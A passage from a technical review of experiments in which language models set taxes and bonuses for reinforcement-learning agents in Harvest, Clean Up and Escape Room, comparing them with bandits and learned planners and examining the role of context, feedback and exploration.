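There is also evidence that a model's explanations carry information about its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether these explanations helped other models predict what the model would do. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Open contradictions may also be rare. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, among agents that failed a task about waiting or eating, between 0.4% and 1.9% of rationales argued for both. The rate was highest where the text contained the most reasoning words. But that count covers only one kind of contradiction and would miss a mistake like the one in Harvest.

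*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against relying on a single explanation, because the same model can explain the same choice differently from one run to the next. The low temperature makes the explanation more repeatable, but not more accurate. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes than these two, but developers publish little evidence of how trustworthy their models' explanations are. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports comprehensive tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning.

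A rationale is still useful as a source of ideas to test. If a model writes that a higher cleaning bonus caused the larger harvest, a researcher can change that bonus alone and retrain the agents.

### Removing the description

To find out how much the context contributes, Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced it with a bare mathematical task. The model had to maximize an unknown function of three numbers, w(x, y, z), and saw only its earlier inputs and their outputs. For the Escape Room, the model chose five inputs, and a sixth number stood for the active lever. Performance was clearly worse without the description for both models in all three environments, with 10 seeds each.

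The printed examples suggest that a description of Clean Up helps by narrowing the search. With one, both models set the bonus for "other actions" to zero from the first attempt, which left only two numbers to search. Without it, the three inputs look alike. In the example with no description, the model started with all three at 1.5, then lowered only the first, to 1.0 and then 0.5, leaving the third at 1.5. These early attempts did slightly better than the first ones with a description (21 and 22 apples against 17), so the benefit in Clean Up may come later in the search.

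In Harvest, the first attempts with a description produced about 50 apples for GPT-4o mini and 46 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, close to the averages the two models eventually reached. First attempts with the bare example produced about 4. But a description doesn't guarantee a good start. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older model, began with rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and got 3 apples, although its prompt explained the danger of overharvesting.

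Besides the description, the bare prompts left out the observations in the history, such as the number of cleaning actions. Gasztowtt and colleagues report that the newer models often did well without these observations when they still had the context, so the description probably accounts for most of the difference.

Studies of other tasks found similar results. *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) repeated an experiment in which a language model predicts how well different settings of a machine-learning program will work. The predictions were clearly worse without the problem description and the names of the settings, especially when the model had seen few results. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on unknown functions and low-level computer code, and concluded that they depend more on what the model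 learned in training than on the feedback they collect.

### General knowledge or familiarity with the benchmark?

A description of the game could help because the model knows in general how taxes affect behaviour and how shared resources run out, or because it recognizes the game and has seen solutions to it. Only the general knowledge would be of much use in a new environment.

Both explanations are plausible here. Commons Harvest and Clean Up are well-known research environments, and the bonuses in Clean Up follow the 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues. A model is less likely to have memorized the best Harvest taxes, since they depend on Gasztowtt and colleagues' own tax multiplier. The risk of memorization is greater for newer models, whose training data may include Gasztowtt and colleagues' paper, with its tax rates and apple counts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports signs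 that 96% of the examples in HumanEval, a programming test, had leaked into the training data of one recent model. It also cautions that a model can predict a text well without having memorized it.

Changing the names is one way to test for recall. *LLM-ACES* (2026) had Qwen3-32B find the equations behind a set of data. It recovered 17 of 63 systems exactly with the original names, but only 2 with neutral labels such as x₀ and x₁. The paper interprets this as a sign of memorization, but neutral labels also remove legitimate clues. Labeling a variable as population size, for instance, gives a model good reason to expect growth to slow as the population gets crowded. The bare prompts for Harvest have the same weakness, because they remove the game's meaning along with its name.

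A better test would describe the orchard as a fishery and still explain how the stock recovers, but change the growth rates so that the best taxes are different. A model should still do well if it has useful general knowledge, but not if it relied on remembered rates.

Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HapBO*, used several such checks. In their method, a language model describes once, before the search begins, where good settings are likely to be, and a conventional algorithm uses that description throughout the search. To see what the model already knew, they asked for its best guess without showing it any results. They then measured how much of the gap between an average setting and the best one the guess closed:

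- For tuning machine-learning programs, it closed 48–68% of the gap, depending on the type of program.
- For choosing where to stimulate a rat's brain, the guess was worse than average, at −12%.
- When they named a standard mathematical test function, the model gave its exact optimum.

The model recognized one function without being given its name, but its guess followed the altered description in the prompt instead of the textbook solution. Giroux and colleagues also created a new tuning task with 750 possible settings and no published results, and their method still did best. This is good evidence that general knowledge helps with tuning.

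For Harvest, the equivalent test would be to ask the model for tax rates before showing it any history, with and without the benchmark's name, and then to repeat the test in an unpublished environment. Giroux and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for signs of recall. That check is weaker because a model may recall an answer without mentioning the recall in its reasoning.

### Irrelevant and false information

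Gasztowtt and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, such as "George Washington knew better than to cut down an apple tree", to many of the prompts. They ran Gemini 1.5 Flash in Harvest with and without these sentences, using 10 seeds and 90 proposals per run, and found that the sentences did no measurable harm.

The sentence about six agents wearing red and one wearing yellow is somewhat relevant, because it reveals that there are seven agents, which the Harvest context leaves out. Most of the others are easy to ignore because they have nothing to do with taxes. A false statement about the results would be a harder test.

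The printed Escape Room prompt for GPT-4o mini contains such a statement by accident. According to its history, the door "remained closed" in an episode where the group earned 28 per step, the maximum, which is impossible with a closed door. The history also numbers the levers 0 to 2, while the context numbers them 1 to 3. GPT-4o mini didn't comment on either problem and proposed the same bonuses that had earned 28. In this case the reported reward was enough to guide the proposal, but one reply can't show how often false reports lead a model to make worse proposals.

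Giroux and colleagues tested the effect of false information by giving each method a description that pointed to the worst settings. Their own method performed worse at first and then largely recovered, because its search algorithm could override the description as results came in. In the tax task, the language model itself has to weigh the description against the results.

### Different prompts for different models

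The two models also received different information, as the printed prompts show.

| Environment | Only in GPT-4o mini's context | Only in Gemini 1.5 Flash's context |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Untaxed agents overharvest, which can leave the orchard barren | |
| Clean Up | | There are seven agents |
| Escape Room | The model knows nothing about the rules | The door is closed at first and pays 10 once open |

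The difference is especially important in Escape Room, where a designer told about the 10 points can work out that the lever needs a bonus but the door doesn't. GPT-4o mini had to infer this from the history. In Harvest, GPT-4o mini had the advantage because its context explained the problem the taxes were meant to solve.

The prompts could therefore cause a difference in payoff between the models, or produce a tie if the weaker model had the better description. The context test has a similar problem because both models received the same bare prompts, but their full prompts contained different facts. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show which model makes better use of a description.

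Wording alone might matter less. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gave GPT-5 the same information in five different wordings. The model scored 100% on four tasks with every wording and averaged 82.5% on the hardest task, with a spread of about 3 points. The Escape Room prompts, however, differ in the facts they give.

Redko and colleagues avoided the problem by testing three models with identical prompts and the same number of trials. For the tax and bonus tasks, researchers could also run each model on both versions of the prompt to measure how much of the difference in payoff comes from the model and how much from the information it received.

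## How the results of past attempts are fed back

The description of the game stays the same throughout a run, while the history grows by one entry after every proposal. These entries are the model's only source of information about how the agents responded.

### One turn of the loop

In Harvest, one turn of the loop that Gasztowtt and colleagues built works like this:

1. A program sends the model the context, the history so far and the query.
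2. The model replies with a rationale and three tax rates. The program finds the rates by their format and sets them in the environment.
3. The program resets the seven agents to their pretrained weights.
4. The agents play five episodes under the new rates and learn from them.
5. The agents play three more episodes to measure the payoff, which is the average number of apples per agent.
6. The program adds the rates and the rounded payoff to the history, sometimes with a remark about what happened, and the next turn begins.

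Each Harvest run had 90 proposals, so the agents played 720 episodes. The other two environments use the same steps with different numbers.

| Environment | Agents start from | Episodes to adapt | Episodes to measure | Proposals per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Pretrained weights | 5 | 3 | 90 |
| Clean Up | Pretrained weights | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Contextual Escape Room | Untrained networks | 500 or 2,000 | 1 | 100 |

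The paper gives both numbers for the Escape Room in different places. Each Escape Room episode lasts only five steps, so even 2,000 episodes total only 10,000 steps.

The last step leaves out most of what happened. In Harvest, the program counts the apples in the orchard at every step, but the model's feedback includes only whether any remained at the end. The AI Economist and MetaGrad could use the whole series of counts. In Clean Up, the model gets the total numbers of cleaning actions and regrown apples. These totals don't show whether the agents cleaned early or late, or whether one agent took most of the apples.

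### Pretraining and resets

In Harvest and Clean Up, all seven agents share one neural network. Its inputs include the agent's number and the current tax rates or bonuses, so it can learn to behave differently under different taxes.

In pretraining, the whole network first learns to play without taxes or bonuses. The researchers then freeze the layers that process the agent's view of the grid and train the layers that choose actions and estimate future rewards, using parallel games with 27 uniformly chosen settings. Because the agents have already experienced a range of taxes before the model makes its first proposal, a few episodes can be enough for them to adapt to a new one.

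Resetting the agents makes the results comparable because the order of the proposals no longer matters. Without a reset, if the model proposed a 50% tax and then a 10% tax, agents that had just learned to leave apples alone might need several episodes to start picking again, which would make the 10% tax look worse than it is. Earlier training can have a large effect on a group. In the mushroom experiment by Willis and colleagues, agents learned the better behaviour only if the group grew gradually.

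The resets also mean that the payoff measures only how a group with no experience of the earlier proposals behaves after a short period of adjustment. Real taxpayers would still remember last year's rates when a government introduced new ones.

### The tax rate at which picking stops paying

As calculated earlier, an agent loses by picking an apple if its tax rate is above about 0.29. At a rate of 0.25, for example, the tax of 4 × 0.25 = 1 cancels the reward for the apple, so the agent gains only its share of the refund of that tax, 0.14. Refunds from other agents' taxes don't affect the calculation, because the agent receives them whether or not it picks.

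| Tax rate | Change in reward from picking an apple |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.66 |
| 0.20 | +0.31 |
| 0.25 | +0.14 |
| 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.40 | −0.37 |
| 0.50 | −0.71 |

The effect depends mostly on which brackets have rates above 0.29. The first bracket applies to agents that have picked few apples in the past 10 steps. If its rate is above 0.29, even the slowest picker loses by taking an apple, so the agents will probably stop harvesting. If only the upper two rates are above 0.29, as with rates of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, an agent gains from picking slowly and loses from picking fast, which is what the orchard needs.

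The 14 Harvest attempts in the printed prompts, including one from the test without a description, fit the calculation. The seven with a first rate of 0.25 or less produced between 35 and 50 apples per agent, and the seven with a first rate of 0.30 or more produced between 3 and 9. In the two attempts in Gemini 1.5 Flash's history, rates of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 produced about 46 apples, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, nearly the same numbers in reverse order, produced about 6. Some MetaGrad runs also raised the first rate a lot, and their agents stopped harvesting.

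Gemini 1.0 Pro, the oldest model in the paper, had enough results in its printed history to find this boundary:

| Attempt | Tax rates | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 | 47 |
| 6 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 4 |
| Reply | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | |

The model's output suggested that slightly higher taxes might improve on attempt 5. But attempt 3 had already failed with a first rate of 0.30, and under the formula the new rates make every apple a small loss. The model treated the taxes only as "high" or "low" and did not single out the first rate, which was the important one.

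### Noisy results

In Harvest, apples regrow at random, so the same taxes can lead to different harvests. Gasztowtt and colleagues tried measuring each proposal over one episode and over three. The language models needed three, while all the other methods did best with one. In Clean Up, which is noisier, the bandits and the AI Economist also used three. One episode was enough for every method in the Escape Room. These comparisons used only three seeds per setting for most methods, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

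The paper doesn't explain why the language models were more sensitive to noise, but the form of the history is a likely reason. A bandit averages all the results for an arm, and a planner network changes its weights only slightly after each one. A language model gets each result as a rounded number, with no sign of how reliable it is. In GPT-4o mini's Harvest example, the unlucky 35 apples of attempt 5 look as reliable as the 50 of attempt 1. Adding the lowest and highest of the three harvests to each line would be an easy way to show the model how much they vary.

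Averaging three independent episodes reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. However, all three episodes use the same trained agents, so anything unusual the agents happened to learn while adapting affects all three results. Averaging out this variation between training runs requires resetting the agents and training them again under the same rates.

### What to report besides the payoff

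Gasztowtt and colleagues also left the extra observations out of the history to test whether they help. Gemini 1.0 Pro did better with the observations. The researchers used it for their published comparison because the newer, stronger models often did well either way and gave mixed results. The evidence for a benefit therefore comes from that one model. The AI Economist and MetaGrad again gained nothing from their own, more detailed observations.

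Some observations are still likely to help, because the same payoff can have different causes. A poor harvest in the orchard can mean that taxes were too low and the agents ate all the apples, or that taxes were too high and they stopped picking. The payoff may be the same in both cases, but the designer should raise taxes in the first and lower them in the second. An observation that apples remained at the end of the episode suggests that taxes were too high.

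In Clean Up, observations can show progress before the payoff changes. The next table combines the printed histories of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Cleaning bonus | Cleaning actions | Apples that grew back | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 22 | 0 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 0 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 3 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 101 | 1 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 108 | 15 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 36 | 22 |

The harvesting bonus also varied between these attempts, so the table isn't a clean test of the cleaning bonus, but it does show the problem. The agents seem to start with about 17 apples each, and the harvest stays at 17 until the river is clean enough for more to grow. From the payoff alone, a designer would see no improvement when cleaning actions rose from 22 to 101. With the cleaning count, the designer can see that the bonus is working and that the agents may just need to clean more.

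Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, calls this kind of ambiguity "feedback aliasing" and tested the effect of richer feedback on newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a Python program that chose the agents' actions, and ten agents all ran the same program. After each test the model saw its program and the results, and wrote an improved version. It did this three times. In one condition the results consisted of the average reward per agent. In the other, the model also received four social metrics with short definitions:

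- Efficiency is the group's total reward per step.
- Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and falls as their rewards diverge.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards, so it is higher if apples last until late in the episode.
- Peace is the average number of agents that rivals haven't temporarily knocked out of the game.

Efficiency is the average reward on another scale, so only the other three metrics added information. The model's instruction in both conditions was to maximize reward.

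Gallego used a version of Clean Up and a game called Gathering, in which apples reappear after 25 steps and agents can temporarily remove each other from the game by shooting. The table gives the total reward per step, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Game | Model | Reward only | With social metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 (1.16–2.57) | 2.75 (1.44–3.49) |
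| Clean Up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 (1.04–1.32) | 1.37 (1.16–1.73) |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 (4.48–4.63) | 4.59 (4.50–4.65) |
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 (3.39–3.56) | 3.53 (1.60–4.58) |

The metrics helped in Clean Up and made little difference in Gathering. According to Gallego, this is because too little cleaning and too much cleaning can produce the same reward in Clean Up. Too little cleaning limits apple growth, which lowers sustainability, and too much leaves the cleaners working while others collect the apples, which lowers equality. Gathering has no such opposite mistakes, so the reward is enough to guide the model.

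The programs Gallego printed are consistent with this. The one written with social metrics assigned more agents to cleaning as pollution rose, while the one written with reward alone only ever allowed the same four agents to clean.

The explanation is plausible, but Gallego didn't test it separately, for instance by giving the model only sustainability and equality. Each condition had three runs, and the ranges overlap. The definitions may also have helped by themselves, since they mention preserving resources and sharing rewards fairly, which are useful hints in Clean Up whatever the numbers are.

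The result carries over only partly to reward design. Gallego's agents do what the program tells them, while a reward designer must wait to see what self-interested agents learn. Reward designers also need to distinguish opposite mistakes, though, and the counts of cleaning actions and regrown apples in Gasztowtt and colleagues' Clean Up history already partly allow this. It is less clear why Gallego's strong models benefited when Gasztowtt and colleagues' stronger models often didn't need the extra observations. One possible reason is that a whole program can go wrong in many more ways than three numbers can.

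Urgun and Gungor (2026) provide more direct evidence from cooperating teams. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, they compared two designers with the same model and tools. One also received measurements of which actions a reward favoured, or of how it divided credit. That designer produced better rewards in all three tasks, although the difference was small in one.

### Small changes to past proposals

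Gasztowtt and colleagues report that their models could get stuck because they made only small adjustments to past proposals. In all of the paper's three printed examples, GPT-4o mini repeated the best earlier proposal. This was sensible in the Escape Room, where the group had already earned the maximum, but it was a missed opportunity in Clean Up. There, the harvest had just risen from 17 to 22 after the model raised the cleaning bonus from 0.5 to 1.5 and the harvesting bonus from 2.0 to 2.5, and it could have raised both as high as 3.

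Whole runs in Clean Up showed a similar pattern. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically ended with bonuses of about 0.5 for harvesting, 2.0 for cleaning and 0.05 for other actions. The AI Economist ended with a higher cleaning bonus of 2.75, the same other two bonuses, and a larger harvest. Gemini raised the cleaning bonus further in some runs but not in others. According to Gasztowtt and colleagues, the models tended to avoid extreme values, especially where the best incentive was counterintuitive. It was counterintuitive in Clean Up because the goal was more apples, yet even at Gemini's typical settings an agent earned 1.0 for cleaning and only 0.6 for picking an apple.

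Making the replies more random doesn't seem to solve the problem. Gasztowtt and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, and chose 0.01 for all three environments.

Redko and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models. They gave each model ten random points on a simple two-dimensional function and asked it to propose five more. The next proposal was always close to the best point so far, even when they told the model to act as a Bayesian optimizer, a type of algorithm designed to sample regions where it has little data.

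How much this matters depends on the problem. Redko and colleagues gave three language models and CMA-ES, a standard search algorithm, 50 trials on each of several sets of unknown functions. On functions with many good solutions, the language models won about 82 out of 100 comparisons on average. On physics-based problems, where the good solutions were isolated, they won about 40. They explored only 22% of the search range on those problems, compared with 71% for CMA-ES. A hybrid called Centaur, in which a language model can replace CMA-ES's proposals and CMA-ES learns from the results, beat the language models alone on about 67 of the 100 physics problems.

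Making small changes to earlier solutions can also help. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on eight tasks such as planning routes and finding equations. In each of 30 rounds, a program picked some of the best solutions so far and the model wrote ten variations. The most successful models made frequent small improvements, and their solutions became more alike over time. Weaker models kept moving to very different solutions, occasionally improved a lot, and then stopped improving. The novelty of a model's solutions didn't predict its final result.

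Those tasks were easier to search than tax design. The program kept a pool of good solutions, so one bad step did little harm, and in most of the tasks the same solution always got the same score. A tax designer has only one history of attempts to work from, and the same tax can get different results each time it is tried.

These studies suggest that small steps work well from a good starting point. In Harvest, the first proposals of both main models were already close to their final results, so they had little need for a large step. But in Clean Up, the best cleaning bonus is far from a low one, and a designer that starts low gets the same result, 17 apples, after every small step.

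*LLM Economist* (2025) keeps only the best past attempts in the designer's history, prompts the designer to explore first and then exploit what it has found, and caps each change in a tax rate at 20 percentage points. The cap prevents wild swings but also rules out large jumps. In Harvest, keeping only the best attempts would remove the failures that show where the agents stop picking.

### Which kinds of feedback help with reward programs

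The broadest comparison of feedback methods so far comes from single robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, tested 30 design choices for loops in which a language model writes reward code, a robot trains under it in simulation, and the model revises the code. The researchers switched on each choice in up to three existing methods and measured the change in score on nine tasks, with five seeds each. Four choices clearly helped:

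- The prompt includes a history of four turns.
- The model receives its feedback in summarized form.
- The method ranks rewards by whether the robot succeeds at the task.
- The method judges a reward by the saved version of the policy that earned the most under that reward during training.

Most of the other choices, many of them more elaborate, showed no clear benefit. They included an analysis of the robot's behaviour, separate feedback on each part of the reward, the environment's source code and tips on reward engineering. Some may have a small effect that nine tasks were too few to detect. With 30 choices, one of the four successes could be due to chance.

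The same researchers tested how much feedback helps by giving Eureka 16 attempts per task and varying how many it made before seeing results. On seven of ten tasks, this made little difference. On the other three, which were harder, Eureka did worst when it made all 16 attempts at once, without feedback. A fourth hard task showed the opposite trend, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Later rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing reward terms and rarely changed the structure of the reward.

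Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and the tests covered only robot control, so the results are at best a guide for populations. Summaries should carry over most easily, since the tax and bonus histories already summarize each attempt in a line or two. The best history length may differ, because each turn in the robot experiments contains a whole program and its training statistics. Dozens of short tax results take little space, and the older ones help average out noise.

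Judging a reward function by the saved policy with the highest total reward could be misleading when agents are self-interested. Each agent has its own total reward, so there may be no single point in training that is best for all of them. If the agents cooperate halfway through training and later learn to exploit one another, choosing the halfway policy would give the designer a good score for behaviour that doesn't last. Cooperating agents that all receive the same reward have less reason to start exploiting one another.

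## Results against bandits and learned planners in three social dilemmas

Gasztowtt and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with five other methods: two planner networks (the AI Economist and MetaGrad) and three bandits (ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling). They ran each method with 10 seeds in each environment. The language models' proposals converged much sooner than those of any other method. The language models' payoffs were close to the best in Harvest and the Escape Room, but lower than the AI Economist's in Clean Up.

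### Payoffs and speed

In the table, payoff is apples per agent in Harvest and Clean Up, and the group's reward per step in the Escape Room. Time is the number of steps in validation episodes (those used to measure payoff) before a run settled. The ± figures are standard errors, which show how much an average might vary with different seeds.

| Method | Harvest payoff | Harvest time (thousands) | Clean Up payoff | Clean Up time (thousands) | Escape Room payoff | Escape Room time |
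|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 ± 0.7 | 36 ± 2 | 35.6 ± 0.7 | 90 ± 5 | 25.3 ± 1.7 | 32 ± 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 ± 2.4 | 51 ± 1 | 39.2 ± 2.2 | 89 ± 5 | 24.4 ± 1.6 | 34 ± 5 |
| AI Economist | 44.7 ± 0.7 | 984 ± 108 | 43.9 ± 1.0 | 2,465 ± 149 | 23.5 ± 0.5 | 5,050 ± 591 |
| ε-greedy | 44.0 ± 0.4 | 587 ± 122 | 38.2 ± 1.1 | 2,003 ± 307 | 24.0 ± 0.2 | 4,840 ± 593 |
| UCB | 47.5 ± 0.1 | 1,574 ± 22 | 25.9 ± 0.6 | – | 26.4 ± 0.1 | 4,301 ± 31 |
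| Thompson sampling | 32.4 ± 0.3 | 2,195 ± 104 | 26.6 ± 0.5 | – | 25.1 ± 0.2 | 8,126 ± 196 |
| MetaGrad | 16.5 ± 2.1 | – | 16.4 ± 0.2 | – | 2.5 ± 3.3 | – |

A dash means that the method didn't settle or achieved only a trivial result. Its payoff then comes from the end of the run.

In Harvest, GPT-4o mini finished about one apple behind UCB, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Gemini's average was similar to the AI Economist's, but its runs varied much more. Its standard error of 2.4 over 10 seeds means that a single run typically differed from its average by 7 or 8 apples, compared with about 2 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini would therefore have been the safer choice for someone who could do only one run.

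### From timesteps to proposals

Timesteps understate the difference in Harvest because the language models used three validation episodes per proposal and their rivals used one. An episode has 1,000 steps, so GPT-4o mini needed

36,000 / (3 × 1,000) = 12 proposals,

and the AI Economist needed 984,000 / 1,000 = 984. In Clean Up, both used three episodes, which gives 90,000 / 3,000 = 30 proposals against 2,465,000 / 3,000 ≈ 822. In the Escape Room, each proposal had one validation episode of five steps, which gives 32 / 5 ≈ 6 against 5,050 / 5 = 1,010.

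Each Harvest proposal also takes five episodes of adaptation, so a language model uses 5 + 3 = 8 episodes per proposal and the other methods in the table below use 5 + 1 = 6. The table's last column includes the adaptation episodes.

| Method | Harvest proposals | Clean Up proposals | Escape Room proposals | Harvest episodes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 30 | 6 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17 | 30 | 7 | 136 |
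| AI Economist | 984 | 822 | 1,010 | 5,904 |
| ε-greedy | 587 | 668 | 968 | 3,522 |
| UCB | 1,574 | – | 860 | 9,444 |
| Thompson sampling | 2,195 | – | 1,625 | 13,170 |

By this count, the AI Economist needed about 60 times as many episodes as GPT-4o mini in Harvest. The ratio is 27 if only validation steps are counted. Gasztowtt and colleagues reported validation steps and noted that this put their own method at a disadvantage. Neither count includes the agents' pretraining.

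The models were fast in Harvest largely because their first proposals were already close to their final results. The bandits started without prior knowledge, but a researcher could have built some in. In Clean Up, for example, fixing the bonus for "other actions" at zero, as both models did at first, would have cut UCB's 1,331 arms to 11 × 11 = 121.

### Where the language models fell short

The language models lost most clearly in Clean Up, where the AI Economist reached 43.9 apples per agent, Gemini 39.2 and GPT-4o mini 35.6. Agents collect about 17 apples each even when nobody cleans enough for more to grow, so it is better to compare the gains above 17. GPT-4o mini achieved about 69% of the AI Economist's gain and Gemini about 83%. GPT-4o mini also finished below the simple ε-greedy bandit, which reached 38.2. MetaGrad reached 16.4, which means that its agents harvested roughly the starting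 stock and nothing more.

Gasztowtt and colleagues attribute the gap to Gemini's lower cleaning bonus, about 2.0 against the AI Economist's 2.75. After the penalty for cleaning, an agent earned 1.0 per cleaning action under Gemini's bonus and 1.75 under the AI Economist's. Gemini set a higher bonus in some runs, which may be why its results varied so much.

This explanation fits the averages, but the bonus alone doesn't determine the harvest. In the printed history of Gemini 1.0 Pro, the older model, a cleaning bonus of 1.0 led to 120 cleaning actions, 143 new apples and a harvest of 38 per agent. In GPT-4o mini's history, a bonus of 1.5 led to 150 cleaning actions but only 36 new apples and a harvest of 22. When the agents clean may matter as much as how often, since apples need time to grow after the river is clean. The two experiments may also have used slightly different settings. Rerunning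 both sets of final bonuses with the same newly trained agents would show how much of the gap the cleaning bonus explains.

The Escape Room has a known optimum of 28 per step. GPT-4o mini reached 90% of it and Gemini 87%, compared with 94% for UCB, 90% for Thompson sampling, 86% for ε-greedy and 84% for the AI Economist. With standard errors of 1.7 and 1.6, the language models' results can't be distinguished from those of any of these four methods.

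Part of the shortfall probably comes from the agents. If a third agent joins the two at the lever, it gives up 10 at the door and pays the penalty of 1, so the group earns 17 in that step. One such step in an episode of five lowers the average to

(4 × 28 + 17) / 5 = 25.8.

This exact score appears twice in GPT-4o mini's printed history, after proposals that sent the agents to the right places on every other step.

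Gemini made a more serious mistake in its printed history, where all three attempts gave the active lever a bonus of 4.5 or 5.0 but also gave the door a bonus between 2.5 and 4.5. Three or four agents went to the door and only one went to the lever, so the door stayed shut. MetaGrad made much the same mistake and didn't recover. Gemini usually recovered, since its runs settled after about seven proposals on average.

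### How fair was the comparison?

Gasztowtt and colleagues stopped the language-model runs early because of the cost of querying the models, after 90 proposals in Harvest, 60 in Clean Up and 100 in the Escape Room. But the whole project spent only about $100 on queries, compared with roughly $4,000 on rented graphics processors for training. Stopping early leaves open whether the models would later have found the higher cleaning bonus in Clean Up or drifted away from good settings.

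The rule for deciding when a run had settled also differed. The smoothed payoff had to change by less than 5% within a window of 10 proposals for the language models and 400 for the other methods, with both windows doubled in Clean Up. A language model still improving by 6% every 400 proposals would therefore count as settled, while another method improving at the same rate would not. The reported times seem to mark the start of the window, because GPT-4o mini's average in the Escape Room was 6 proposals, which is shorter than the window. If so, the other methods' times don't include the 400 proposals needed to confirm that they had settled.

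Gasztowtt and colleagues chose the windows to match the averaged curves and acknowledge that this involved judgement. The ratios are therefore approximate, though a gap this large is unlikely to come from the windows alone. Counting the proposals each method needs to reach a fixed payoff, such as 40 apples, would avoid having to choose windows.

The choice of bandits also made the gap larger. UCB starts with a first pass through the arms, so it couldn't have settled before 1,331 proposals in Harvest, or 3 × 243 = 729 in the Escape Room, whatever the results. The coarser grid helped UCB by shortening this pass, but in Clean Up it still takes about 4 million validation steps, well beyond the 2.5 million the AI Economist needed to converge. UCB's payoff of 25.9 there may come mostly from trying arms for the first time. Thompson sampling, which also starts by trying many arms, had nearly the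 same payoff.

The final payoff for ε-greedy may understate the best setting it found. The algorithm still picks a random arm in 20% of its proposals in Harvest and Clean Up, and in 10% in the Escape Room, and the averages in the table may include these picks. A designer usually wants one good setting, so it would be useful to retest the best one from each run with new agents.

MetaGrad's agents had only one episode to adapt to each proposal. To check whether this explained its poor results, Gasztowtt and colleagues compared the methods by total episodes, including those used for adaptation. In the Escape Room, this gave MetaGrad 1,000 times as many proposals as the other methods, but the ranking stayed broadly the same. They also write that its learning rate was "very difficult to tune" and that they may have missed the right values, so the result is weak evidence against a well-tuned MetaGrad.

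The language models took less tuning in practice. For Harvest, the researchers tried 32 combinations of settings for the AI Economist and six for the language models, with three seeds each, for totals of 96 and 18 training runs. The convergence times do not include this tuning or the work of writing the prompts.

The paper reports two figures inconsistently, but neither discrepancy changes the ranking. It gives the limit on each Clean Up bonus as both 2 and 3, and the AI Economist's final cleaning bonus of 2.75 shows that the experiments used 3. It also gives the number of adaptation episodes per Escape Room proposal as both 500 and 2,000, so GPT-4o mini's six proposals took about 3,000 or 12,000 episodes. The AI Economist's total changes by the same factor, so the ratio between the two totals stays the same.

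### No replication with newer models

Both language models date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a replication of these experiments with current models. The two most similar recent studies don't use reinforcement-learning agents, so they can't show how well a current model would set taxes for learning agents. In Gallego's study, language models wrote the agents' programs for a version of Clean Up where an apple is worth 1 instead of 0.1 and agents can fire a beam that reduces a rival's reward by 50. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) adds an outer loop to Gallego's method, in which one language model changes the conditions under which another writes the agents' programs.

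Newer models would probably make fewer of the arithmetic mistakes in the printed replies. It is less certain that they would explore in larger steps, since Redko and colleagues found that newer models also tend to take small ones.

### The missing baseline

Gasztowtt and colleagues didn't include Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for problems where each trial takes substantial resources and only a few dozen are possible. This method fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts the payoff of every untested setting and estimates the uncertainty, assuming that similar settings have similar payoffs. Bayesian optimisation can therefore use the results from one set of tax rates to predict the payoffs of similar ones, which the bandits used here can't do.

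A second formula decides what to try next. A common choice is expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[ max(0, f(x) − y∗) ],

where f(x) is the unknown payoff of setting x and y∗ is the best payoff so far. Suppose the best harvest so far is 46 apples. One setting has a prediction of 47 with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1, and another has a prediction of 44 with an uncertainty of 6. The expected improvement is about 1.1 apples for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the method tries the second, although its prediction is lower. Language models rarely take that kind of calculated risk.

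*Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) had already used Bayesian optimisation to set incentives for groups of learning agents, with the same inner and outer loops. In one test, agents learned routes through a simplified part of London's road network with 8 junctions and 13 roads. In 150 rounds of the outer loop, the designer found tolls on three roads that reduced congestion. Another test set incentives for 2,000 agents choosing where to locate themselves. Yang and colleagues also mention an earlier method based on Bayesian optimisation in their paper on MetaGrad, one of the baselines here.

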